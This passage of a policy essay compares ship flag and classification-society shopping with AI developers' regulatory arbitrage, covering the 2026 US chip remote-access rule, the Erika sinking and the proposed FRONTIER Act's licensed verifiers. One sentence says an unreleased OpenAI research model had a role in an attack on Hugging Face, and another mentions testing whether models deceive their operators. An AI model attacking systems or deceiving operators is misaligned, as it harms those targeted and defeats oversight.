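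The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued a rule intended to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains how it works. Since 19 November, a supplier anywhere in the world has needed a US licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre giving "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units on the US government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. An operator can't avoid it by splitting the work among several sites if they run as one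 network.

A data centre that buys chips for European customers and later hands them over to a Chinese customer needs a licence at that point. Centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is, although companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report monthly. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A small state that profits from lenient rules can therefore lose more than the business it attracted. Open ship registries mostly felt this pressure only through the ports.

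The effect was quick. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot gave up a contract for chips in an Indonesian data centre in the same week that BIS announced the rule. By 1 December, Nvidia had told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool*. Moving to another region wouldn't help much, because the licence test depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on where the data centre is. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes an attempt to move to Europe. Smuggling remains possible, and traders in China's grey market began stockpiling chips before the rule came out.

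These companies went to Malaysia for hardware, and nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid a safety audit. The case is still relevant to arbitrage because it shows how a government can stop companies from escaping its rules by moving. States never agreed on a definition of the "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, whereas the American rule simply depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The United States could impose this rule on its own because the most sought-after chips are American designs. No single country has comparable control over the steel, engines or crews that a shipowner needs.

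### Threats to leave, and state laws

In May 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said within days that it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has kept releasing models there. Unlike the delays above, the threat required no action from OpenAI and came while legislators were still negotiating the law. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a 2026 United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer restrictions, but it gives no example of one that has.

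Developers in the United States could move to another state instead of another country. In the essay *Offshore*, cybersecurity scholar Nussbaum (2023) pointed out that companies already choose Delaware for incorporation and South Dakota for trusts, and saw little reason why AI would be different. Moving could let a developer escape a law that applies only to companies based in the state it leaves, but not one that covers anyone who offers a model to that state's residents, as a consumer-protection law might.

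Developers can also try to escape state law by persuading Congress to override it. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it did not become law. Had it become law, developers nationwide could have avoided state AI rules without relocating.

AI developers may also be able to choose among jurisdictions within the EU. The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national differences could lead companies to shop among sandboxes, and notes that some governments moved early partly to attract AI businesses. The benefit of shopping is modest, because a sandbox can't relax the law and completing one creates no presumption that a product complies.

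### The arguments about AI havens

Nussbaum's June 2023 essay, which took offshore finance as its model, is the fullest early forecast of flag shopping for AI. Nussbaum imagined a firm that wanted to sway a neighbouring country's election with machine-written misinformation. A Bermuda holding company would license an algorithm from Ireland, train it on data from a country with weak privacy law, rent a data centre in Brazil and collect the profits in Guernsey. Nussbaum argued that since shipowners manage this kind of arbitrage with huge objects that anyone can track, it should be easier with software.

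As forecast, the corporate chains around rented chips look a good deal like offshore finance. AsiaOne reports that a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba financed a Malaysian firm linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of helping Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. Megaspeed denies diverting any. Unlike in the forecast, the customers were large, well-known developers, and the data centres were too big to hide.

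The argument from ships also has a gap. Flag shopping works because international law obliges other countries to treat the flag state as the ship's main regulator, not because ships are hard to find. No treaty obliges France to accept Bermuda's approval of an AI model as proof that the model is safe. Nussbaum's forecast is more persuasive for small models that a few people can run on a rented server, since a seller of misinformation does not need Europe's permission to reach European readers.

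In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat the same problem as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to comply or to evade, for instance by serving the country from abroad. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders, and a company that finds the extended law too costly can withdraw from the market. Depending on the costs at each step, a country ends up with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

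When more countries are involved, their choices interact. Governments may accept some arbitrage to keep their own rules, or they may harmonise them. One large market may set the standard for everybody, as when Apple adopted the EU's required charging port worldwide. Or each country may insist on its own regime, so that companies have to build separate products or leave the market. The article's central claim is that a government must trade off arbitrage against fragmentation, because rules strict enough to stop companies from exploiting differences between countries also tend to divide the market.

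The chip case follows the game's steps closely. Chinese developers used chips in foreign data centres, the United States extended its law to those data centres, and Moonshot withdrew. The paper also predicted that governments would assert themselves most over things like computing infrastructure, as happened here. The game is less precise as a forecasting tool than this match suggests, because it has no numbers and some version of it could fit almost any outcome. It is more useful for identifying what to measure, mainly the cost of compliance compared with the value of the market. The paper also suggested that Washington's deregulation in 2025 might draw companies to the United States. Most frontier developers outside China were already there, so the policy looks more like Norway's and Denmark's second registers, in which a home country loosens its rules to keep an industry it fears losing.

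OpenAI has used the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" for an advantage that foreign competitors gain without relocating. Its March 2025 submission to the White House argued that Chinese developers benefit in this way when individual American states pass their own AI laws, which burden American companies. But a state law covering everyone who sells in the state would also bind a Chinese seller there, so American companies would be at a disadvantage only in other markets, or where the state couldn't enforce its law against a foreign company.

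In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) disputes the wider argument that a country must drop safety rules to stay ahead. Even if countries are racing, Abiri argues, deregulation would not give one of them a lasting lead, because the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Rules also don't necessarily slow companies down, since clear ones reduce legal uncertainty and investors often prefer regulated markets. Any gain in speed would come with weaker protection against cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that nobody can control.

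The first of these points can also support the opposite argument. If the gap is only 2 per cent, a company can say that it has no room for delay. Abiri would have to reply that such a short lead is not worth much, which is plausible for consumer products but more doubtful for military or cyber uses, where a few months might matter. The European evidence on how much rules slow companies down is mixed. Privacy law delayed some releases, but a late release in one market is not the same as slower development, and the four companies kept building models throughout.

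HumanProgress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* (July 2025) welcomes competition between jurisdictions, arguing that governments, like restaurants, serve people better when customers can go elsewhere. It recommends "flags of convenience" for AI and names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as good ones, mostly for their low taxes and easy company formation. It also warns that a country that regulates AI too heavily could lose the industry and most of its influence over it, as happened with American shipping. The share of the world's shipping capacity registered in the United States fell from half in the 1950s to under 1 per cent.

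That warning is worth taking seriously. The restaurant comparison is much weaker, because a bad choice of restaurant mostly harms the diner, while a badly supervised tanker mostly harms other people. The list of havens also has problems. Estonia is in the EU, so the AI Act applies there in full. Singapore, which the article rates as the most advanced option, is now one of the five countries that need American licences for advanced chips. Low company tax may well attract a start-up, but a frontier developer also needs computing power.

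### Whether a data centre abroad escapes home control

A developer that can't easily move its headquarters might still train its models abroad and hope that its own government has no authority there. To test how far this is likely to work, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) listed 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and recorded the nationality of the company that runs each one. Nationality matters because a government can claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate. Both the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to hand over data held in other countries.

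| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Local company, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for almost half of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of value is 56 per cent. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing power and add the 54 per cent of world capacity that is in the United States. They estimate that the US government could claim some authority over about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity.

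That figure is rough. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building. Information on Chinese projects is scarce, which would make the American share too high. But more than a third of the value has no known operator, and if American companies run about three quarters of that, as they do of the rest, the total would be closer to 90 per cent. The researchers found the projects by asking about "sovereign" computing in each country, so ordinary commercial data centres, many of them American, may be missing.

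An American developer that trains in Brazil on servers run by Amazon or Microsoft therefore stays within reach of its own government, which can reach the developer through its headquarters and the data centre through its operator. A European developer at the same site would in one sense be worse placed, because it would have moved away from its own regulator but come within Washington's reach. But Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from control. The host country has its own claim, the company may resist, and the two governments would probably have to negotiate. The claim also matters only if the home government has a rule it wants to enforce. The November chip rule suggests that Washington values this kind of reach, since it exempted buyers in countries Washington considers risky if their headquarters were American.

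### How far the flag comparison holds

A ship's flag costs little to change, and the flag state's law applies to the ship wherever it sails. Moving a frontier AI developer's headquarters in any meaningful way means relocating thousands of people, and the developer is still subject to the law of every country where it sells. Frontier developers sell mainly to rich countries with capable governments, so this substantially limits what they can gain by moving, provided that those governments inspect.

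The comparison works better for training on rented chips, which Chinese developers did move abroad until the country that designs the chips stepped in. It works best for models that a developer uses only internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company had never released had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. A country of sale has no obvious opportunity to check such a model, because it isn't sold. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU AI Act may cover unreleased models anyway. If that reading is wrong, the countries where a developer keeps its offices and servers will be mostly responsible for overseeing its internal models, as a flag state is for a ship on the high seas.

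## How shipowners choose a classification society

Choosing a flag only partly determines who will inspect the ship, because the larger registers each authorise several classification societies and let the owner pick one. For a new ship, the owner often picks the society whose rules the yard knows, or the one that already classes the rest of the fleet. The choice matters much more when the ship is old and its next big survey is likely to require many repairs, because the owner can leave the society due to carry out that survey and apply to another.

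### From the insurers' book to the owner's certificate

The underwriters who first graded ships had their own money at stake. *Class Acts* (Fuhrmann, 2024) dates their Society for the Registry of Shipping to 1760 and describes its Register Book, which rated ships after a survey of hull and equipment. According to *A study of the roles of classification societies* (Sun, 1999), the early registers were handwritten "Green Books" that graded each ship by letter and number. An underwriter could look up a ship and refuse to insure a bad one or charge more.

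Owners disliked these grades, and in 1799 some of them started a rival register, the Red Book. The two registers competed until both were nearly bankrupt, then merged in 1834 into what is now Lloyd's Register. Owners, merchants and underwriters governed the merged register together, so owners gained a say in the body that judged their ships.

Who paid for classification also changed as the work did. Smith, a Canadian barrister, explains in *On a flood tide*, a survey of the industry, that early surveyors only had to judge whether a sailing ship was sound enough for a single voyage. With iron hulls and steam engines, surveyors had to check the design and monitor the ship throughout its working life. Builders and owners wanted this service, and surveyors needed their cooperation to provide it. Governments later wrote classification into their safety rules, which gave owners another reason to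 pay for it.

A society that depends on owners' fees has an incentive to pass weak ships. Refusing class loses it a client at once, while it will probably get away with passing a weak ship because most weak ships do not break up in any given year. By 1987 an underwriter was attacking the societies' conflicts of interest in the shipping press. *The Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective* (Okere, 2007) reports that a couple of maritime states wanted societies to confine themselves to one role, so that nobody could suspect them of having conflicting loyalties.

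The conflict mattered more because owners could switch societies. In the nineteenth century, most societies served their own country's fleet. Smith describes how open registries and new patterns of shipbuilding loosened those ties after 1945, while newly independent countries founded their own societies. A Greek owner with a Liberian-flagged tanker had no obvious national society and could hire whichever one offered the best service or the easiest survey.

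### How an owner leaves a strict society

Suppose a twenty-year-old tanker is due for its special survey, the renewal survey held every five years. Surveyors have the thickness of the steel measured at thousands of points. The owner must replace any plate that has lost more than the rules allow, often about a quarter of its original thickness. Replacing a few hundred tonnes of steel can take weeks in a repair yard, and the ship may have only five years left to earn the money back.

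Before the certificate runs out, the owner approaches a second society, which sends its own surveyor. That surveyor may inspect only some of the tanks, and may require fewer new plates or allow more time to fit them. If the terms are better, the owner transfers the ship. The second society issues a class certificate, so the insurer still sees a ship in class. If the flag state has authorised it, the society also issues the statutory certificates.

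When an owner moves a ship to another classification society, the first society loses the fees for the rest of the ship's life. That loss gives its surveyors a reason to require fewer repairs the next time they inspect an old tanker with an impatient owner. The option to leave can therefore weaken surveys even for ships that never change society.

Class-hopping worked because the second society often knew little about the ship. Societies kept survey reports confidential, releasing them only with the owner's consent or under a legal order, so the second surveyor depended largely on the owner for the ship's history.

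Fees also discouraged strict surveys. Societies charge largely by a ship's tonnage, so a surveyor who demands 500 tonnes of new steel brings in little more than one who demands 100, and is more likely to lose the client. The societies also wrote their own structural rules and allowances for wear, so the same plate could fail under one society's rules and pass under another's without anybody being dishonest.

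Flag states could have closed this route by authorising only strict societies, but many accepted almost any society. In 2005 the port inspectors' manual for the Asia-Pacific region had codes for 65 recognised organisations, and in nine months inspectors came across another 106 names that had no code. *Flag and Class* (Laursen, 2012) quotes the head of the secretariat of the Paris MoU, the European port inspection agreement, who saw a clear relationship between blacklisted flags and poorly performing societies.

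By the late 1990s the leading societies had agreed on a procedure for transferring ships between them. In 1999, however, Sun still discussed owners who moved substandard ships to avoid strict surveys, and charted the number of ships leaving the French society Bureau Veritas.

### The *Erika*

The *Erika* is the best-documented case of an old tanker changing societies shortly before a disaster. The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by CPEM, France's permanent commission on accidents at sea, traces the ship's history back to the Japanese yard that built it in 1975. The ship was 184 metres long, could carry about 37,000 tonnes, and had a single hull, with one layer of steel between the cargo and the sea.

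| From | Name | Flag | Classification society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | *Glory Ocean* | Panama | Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NK), Japan |
| 1977 | *Intermar Prosperity* | Liberia | NK, then the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) from 1980 |
| 1985 | *South Energy* | Liberia | ABS |
| 1986 | *Jahre Energy* | Liberia | ABS |
| 1990 | *Prime Noble* | Malta | ABS |
| 1993 | *Prime Nobles* | Malta | Bureau Veritas (BV), France |
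| 1994 | *Nobless* | Malta | BV |
| 1996 | *Erika* | Malta | BV, then RINA, Italy, from June 1998 |

All three flags were open registries, and all four societies belonged to IACS. The ship also had four successive managers, and CPEM thought that so many changes might have interrupted its maintenance.

#### What the surveys found

The *Erika*'s weak point was its No. 2 wing tanks, one on each side of the ship just forward of the middle. A tanker sailing without cargo fills some of its tanks with seawater, called ballast, to keep it stable. From 1990 the owners converted several cargo tanks, including these two, to hold only ballast, which keeps oil out of the water that the ship later pumps overboard. Oil had protected the steel in the No. 2 tanks. After the conversion, the steel was exposed alternately to seawater and salty air with almost no coating, and heated cargo in the adjacent tanks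 caused condensation.

Measurements in April 1993 showed that important parts of the structure had lost at least 10 per cent of their thickness. In April 1997 BV's surveyor at Ravenna found losses of up to 19 per cent in the No. 2 tanks, judged their condition unacceptable and required new steel in the worst places.

The manager then approached RINA, which sent a surveyor to the Turkish port of Aliaga in February 1998. The surveyor found holes in the deck, deck plating that had lost between 18 and 68 per cent of its thickness, and cracked frames in the ballast tanks. RINA would not take the ship without major repairs, and the manager dropped a plan to transfer it during a dry-docking in March.

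BV's certificate was due to expire on 4 June. BV extended it for a few days so that the ship could reach a repair yard at Bijela in Montenegro. On 24 June, with the ship in dock, RINA took over its classification. RINA therefore carried out the special survey on a ship it had only just taken on.

The yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel. The owners of one of the *Erika*'s seven sister ships replaced 650 tonnes at its special survey in 2000. That ship was older, and surveyors had every reason to be strict after the *Erika* sank, but the difference is large. Some of the new deck plates were also thinner than the originals, 14 or even 12 millimetres instead of 16. A 12-millimetre plate was already a quarter thinner than the original when fitted, which was all the wear RINA allowed. Nobody checked the welds with X-rays or ultrasound. RINA's surveyor did not send the thickness measurements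 to head office for analysis until September, when the ship was already carrying cargo again.

The next annual survey was due by 15 November 1999. RINA did the engine part in August and reached the ballast tanks on 22 November, at Augusta in Sicily. The surveyor saw that the steel beams under the deck of the No. 2 tanks had thinned, but did not measure them, and told the owner to have them measured before January 2000. The ship kept its class, although a contractor reportedly came aboard at the next port and postponed the measurements for lack of equipment.

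Oil companies also run their own inspections of tankers they may want to hire, and their inspectors visited the *Erika* seven times in its last year. BP refused to approve the ship unless the owner fixed a number of defects. Shell would let it load at its terminals but considered it too old to hire. None of the inspectors entered the ballast tanks, because the ship was usually handling cargo when they visited. Successive masters had noted the corrosion in the tanks, and the inspectors copied down their remarks.

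#### The break-up

The *Erika*, hired by the French company Total, left Dunkirk on 8 December 1999 with almost 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. On 11 December, in the Bay of Biscay, it met gale-force winds and waves of more than six metres. Shortly after midday it began to lean to starboard as oil leaked through a failed bulkhead from a full cargo tank into the empty No. 2 starboard ballast tank.

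The master sent a distress call, corrected the list by pumping out ballast, and cancelled the call. The crew had found three cracks in the deck above the same ballast tank, one of them 2.4 metres long, but he did not report them to the French coastguard until late that evening. Before six the next morning, the side of the tank tore away. CPEM's engineers calculated that, with that tank and the cargo tank beside it open to the sea, the bending force on the hull was more than 60 per cent above the limit. The ship broke in two at 8.21. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew.

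About 20,000 tonnes of oil escaped and polluted 400 kilometres of coast, according to Aquarium La Rochelle's *20 years ago*. Clean-up crews collected 250,000 tonnes of oily waste, and scientists think the spill killed as many as 200,000 seabirds.

The failure began in the tanks that surveyors had been worrying about for six years, but the evidence does not clearly show that the owners found a more lenient society. RINA at first rejected the ship, in stronger terms than BV had used, and CPEM did not establish that BV would have demanded more steel. The owners based their repair list partly on BV's recommendations.

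When CPEM's engineers put the 1998 measurements into the IACS formula for a hull's resistance to bending, the ship passed. The deck was 5.5 per cent above the minimum amidships and 3.4 per cent above it at the No. 2 tanks. CPEM believed both that the surveyors had measured too few points and that the steel wasted away very quickly in the 16 months that followed. Neither explanation requires a corrupt surveyor, but both are more likely when a society is surveying a ship for the first time and does not know which tanks have been rusting fastest.

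CPEM also found that the societies that classed the eight sister ships had exchanged no information about them, although most had suffered structural problems. On one of them, stiffeners came loose in 1986 and deck stiffeners broke in 1987. A surveyor at Bijela who knew this might well have asked for more than 100 tonnes.

### The *Prestige*

Three years later the *Prestige*, a Bahamian-flagged tanker also carrying heavy fuel oil, suffered hull damage in a storm off north-west Spain. It sank on 19 November 2002 and released about 63,000 tonnes, roughly three times as much as the *Erika*.

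The *Prestige* was also old, at 26, but its history with class was different. ABS had overseen its construction in Japan in 1976 and was still its classification society when it sank on 19 November 2002. On 14 November, with the *Prestige* damaged but still afloat, ABS said the ship had passed a special survey in Guangzhou, China, in May 2001 and an annual survey in Dubai in May 2002. ABS also said the ship complied with all class requirements, including the stricter programme that IACS had introduced for older tankers (Marine Link, 2002).

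The *Prestige*'s society was defending its own work the day after the accident, so its account is not neutral, but nothing in this record looks like class hopping. The owners used a leading society and kept its surveys up to date, but the hull failed six months after a surveyor had passed it. Sharing records between societies would not have helped, because the society in charge already had all of them. A closer inspection of the steel might have helped, or a rule that retired such ships earlier. Lawsuits against both societies followed, with very different results.

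### What the inspection data show

Two wrecks are too few to show how common hopping was. Port authorities consider a ship's flag and society when deciding which ships to inspect, so an owner might change either one to reduce the chance of inspection. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, tested this idea on six years of port inspection records covering 7,500 vessels.

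The two economists used a bivariate probit model. A probit model estimates how a ship's characteristics, such as its condition, change the probability of a yes-or-no event. The bivariate version estimates the probabilities of two events together, here a change of flag and a change of society, and allows for unrecorded causes that could make both more likely, such as a sale of the ship.

Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and to change society, and ships that had already changed were more likely to change again. The *Erika*, which had eight names, fits both findings.

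The data do not show why ships changed society, however. An owner may have left to escape repairs, or the old society may have expelled the ship, and the records would look much the same. Worn ships also change hands more often, and a new owner may prefer a different society for ordinary reasons. A change of society also does not show that the second one was more lenient. Showing that would require comparing what the two demanded of the same ship. Inspection records may also understate how bad the hoppers' ships are, because if hopping works as owners hope, the most successful hoppers get inspected less.

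*Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, an earlier study by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), links the society more directly to the condition of ships. They analysed 26,515 inspections around the Indian Ocean between 2002 and 2006, and attributed 40 per cent of the explained differences in detention to the ship's age and 31 per cent to the recognised organisation that had certified it. Probably some societies let ships decay and owners of decaying ships also seek out those societies, but the cause matters little to a port inspector deciding which ship to board.

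Insurers' claims records are a useful check because they do not depend on which ships inspectors chose to visit. *Vessel flag or owner change*, from Cefor, the Nordic association of marine insurers, found in 2017 that claims became more frequent around a change of flag for almost all types and ages of ship. Tankers were an exception, with fewer claims in the year they changed flag than tankers that had never changed. These figures cover changes of flag, not of classification society, but they are a reason not to treat every old tanker with new papers as another *Erika*. Tankers may differ because oil companies now screen them so heavily that a bad one has trouble finding legal work under any flag.

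### The case for letting owners choose

The strongest argument for private societies is that few flag states could do the work themselves, which is why they delegate it. Smith puts Bureau Veritas's 2009 revenue at €2.65 billion, of which 12 per cent, or about €320 million, came from marine work. The marine revenue alone is roughly ten times what Liberia, the largest registry, expects to earn from its ships in 2026. A small state could not fund such an organisation from its registration fees, and its ships would be worse off if it tried.

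The societies' expertise is a reason to use them, but it has little bearing on who should choose or pay them. Sun defends the leading societies more broadly, as one of three supports of safety at sea along with flag states and owners, and dismisses critics who want to limit their role. Lloyd's Register helped fund Sun's studies.

Reputation is a better answer to the payment problem. Bureau Veritas also certifies factories, buildings and food, so a scandal over one rusty tanker could cost it far more than one owner's fees. Owners of good ships also care about a society's reputation, since a bad one can lead to extra port inspections and deter the companies that hire ships. A society that accepts every old tanker may therefore earn more fees at first but later lose the owners of new ships.

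Reputation encourages careful surveys only if outsiders can tell them from careless ones. Survey reports were confidential, and a bad survey usually came to light only when a ship broke up. RINA's reputation suffered after the Erika, a tanker it had classed, broke up in 1999 and polluted the coast of Brittany.

Insurers are supposed to put outside pressure on shipowners. They charge more for ships in doubtful class or refuse to cover them, so class is close to compulsory even where the law does not require it. This keeps the worst societies out of much of the trade, but it does much less to distinguish between the leading ones, because an insurer who asks for IACS class will accept any member. The *Erika* was in IACS class all its life and was insured both for its own loss and for damage to others.

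Having somebody other than the owner pay the inspector is also not enough. Oil companies paid for their own tanker inspections because, like the underwriters at Lloyd's, they stood to lose if a ship was bad. When they began these inspections, Shell judged 20 per cent of the ships substandard, BP 30 per cent and Mobil 35 per cent, though nearly all of those ships must have been in class. Their inspectors were independent of the *Erika*'s owner, and CPEM thought them competent and conscientious, with visits that often lasted ten hours or more. They still missed the fatal corrosion because nobody emptied the ballast tanks and let them in.

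## How AI developers could choose a certifier

The four societies that classed the *Erika* sold much the same service, a survey of the ship against structural rules. Outside checks on AI differ far more from one another. A developer that wants an easy examination can therefore choose a narrower check as well as a more lenient firm.

### What the certifiers examine

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard two international bodies published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. Accredited auditors check whether the company has policies on AI, assigns responsibility for the risks, assesses them and corrects its mistakes. The certificate lasts three years, with lighter audits in between. Schellman, whose chief executive objected to the White House accord, certified Anthropic in January 2025. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a company with excellent procedures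 could hold the certificate and still release a dangerous model.

Evaluators such as METR test the models themselves. They may measure, for example, how well a model carries out a cyberattack or whether it tries to deceive its operators. Most write a report without passing or failing the model, and the developer decides how to respond.

Framework auditors check whether a developer did what it promised in its safety framework, the document that says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. A developer that promised little will therefore find this audit easy.

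IVOs, the licensed verifiers that several American proposals rely on, would also judge whether the promises are good enough. They come closest to classification societies, because they would use their own technical methods under a government licence.

| Certifier | What it examines | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 auditor | The company's management of AI | International standards bodies |
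| Evaluator | A model's abilities and behaviour | The evaluator's own tests |
| Framework auditor | The developer's conduct | The developer's own framework |
| IVO | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The IVO's methods, within limits the government sets |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose combining several of these checks. Auditors would have deep access to confidential information, which they would use to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against outside standards. Audits would be graded on four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A developer could still buy the lowest level, but customers and governments would know which level it had bought, whereas insurers could never tell from a class certificate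 how many tanks the surveyor had entered.

### From regulatory markets to private governance

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the idea behind most IVO proposals. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a limit on some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve them. It then requires AI companies to buy regulation from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, while the government checks their results and can withdraw a licence.

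Legislators know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and a rule they write this year may not fit next year's models. A private regulator can hire specialists and change its tests without waiting for a new law. Classification societies have a similar advantage over small flag states.

Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance keeps the licensed bodies but makes certification voluntary. Its safe harbour covers lawsuits over customers' misuse of a developer's models. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of this approach, reports that Ball compares it to bank supervision and that the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

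Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a developer can leave a strict regulator for another licensed one, but it must buy from one of them. Under Ball's voluntary scheme, a developer can also go without a certificate, so no certifier can demand changes that cost more than the legal protection is worth. The government could make the protection more generous to attract developers, but then victims of misuse would have less chance of compensation.

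### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the fullest American attempt to write licensed verification into law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model, welcomed it as the most complete federal framework so far for third-party verification. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs.

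The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None, but it must publish a report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Annual audit by a third party |
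| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Annual audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes much cheaper, a developer could build a dangerous model and remain in a tier with no outside check, and only Congress could change that.

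#### The annual audit

A large developer would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. But the auditor doesn't need a licence, and the developer doesn't need official approval for its choice.

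The auditor must have access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Minimum federal requirements would limit how little a developer can promise in its framework, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed the framework it wrote.

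#### The licensed verifier

A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. This duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client.

The IVO decides how often to report, but at least every six months, and must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't suppress a bad report after receiving it, though section 5, which covers IVOs, doesn't stop the developer and the IVO from discussing a draft. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is enough. The Under Secretary receives that opinion too. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the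 IVO must report within a week. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce an IVO's findings. No accident or complaint is needed, so this power offers the best chance of catching a lenient IVO early.

IVOs apply a much looser standard than a classification society's rules for steel. Safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest IVOs could disagree widely about the benefits of a model that speeds up medical research but also makes it easier to design a pathogen. An IVO that wanted to keep a client could choose the more generous estimate without writing anything false.

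#### Keeping and losing a licence

An applicant for a licence must submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them current, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary may license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that its plan is materially misleading, that it has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, that a change has compromised its independence, or that new technology has made its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence after finding that the IVO has breached its duties under section 5 or that the models it verified fall short of acceptable safety.

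An IVO can keep its licence despite that last ground if it identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives a cautious IVO a good reason to report problems in writing, while surveyors of old tankers often had no such reason.

The licence matters more because an IVO has little else to lose. Section 5 sets fines of up to $1 million a day per violation for developers but none for IVOs. A licensed IVO is also immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. Without some protection, most firms might refuse work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity is so broad that people who lose only property could not sue even a dishonest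 IVO.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence from the AI industry, and barriers to new firms. The bill does not require it to record how often developers change IVOs or whether strict IVOs lose clients, which would be the most direct evidence of arbitrage.

### Changing verifiers under the bill

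Section 5 contains no rule on changing IVOs. A developer could choose any licensed IVO, dismiss it without giving a reason and hire another. It would not need permission or have to give notice, and the old IVO would have no duty to brief the new one. The bill sets no minimum or maximum term. It also gives a developer no grace period to find a replacement if the government revokes its IVO's licence.

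Other provisions make it harder to escape a bad report by switching IVOs. The Under Secretary already has every report the first IVO submitted. Both the IVO and the developer must keep the unredacted reports and supporting material for five years, and the new IVO can demand whatever records it reasonably needs. After each assessment, the developer must tell the Under Secretary the name of its IVO.

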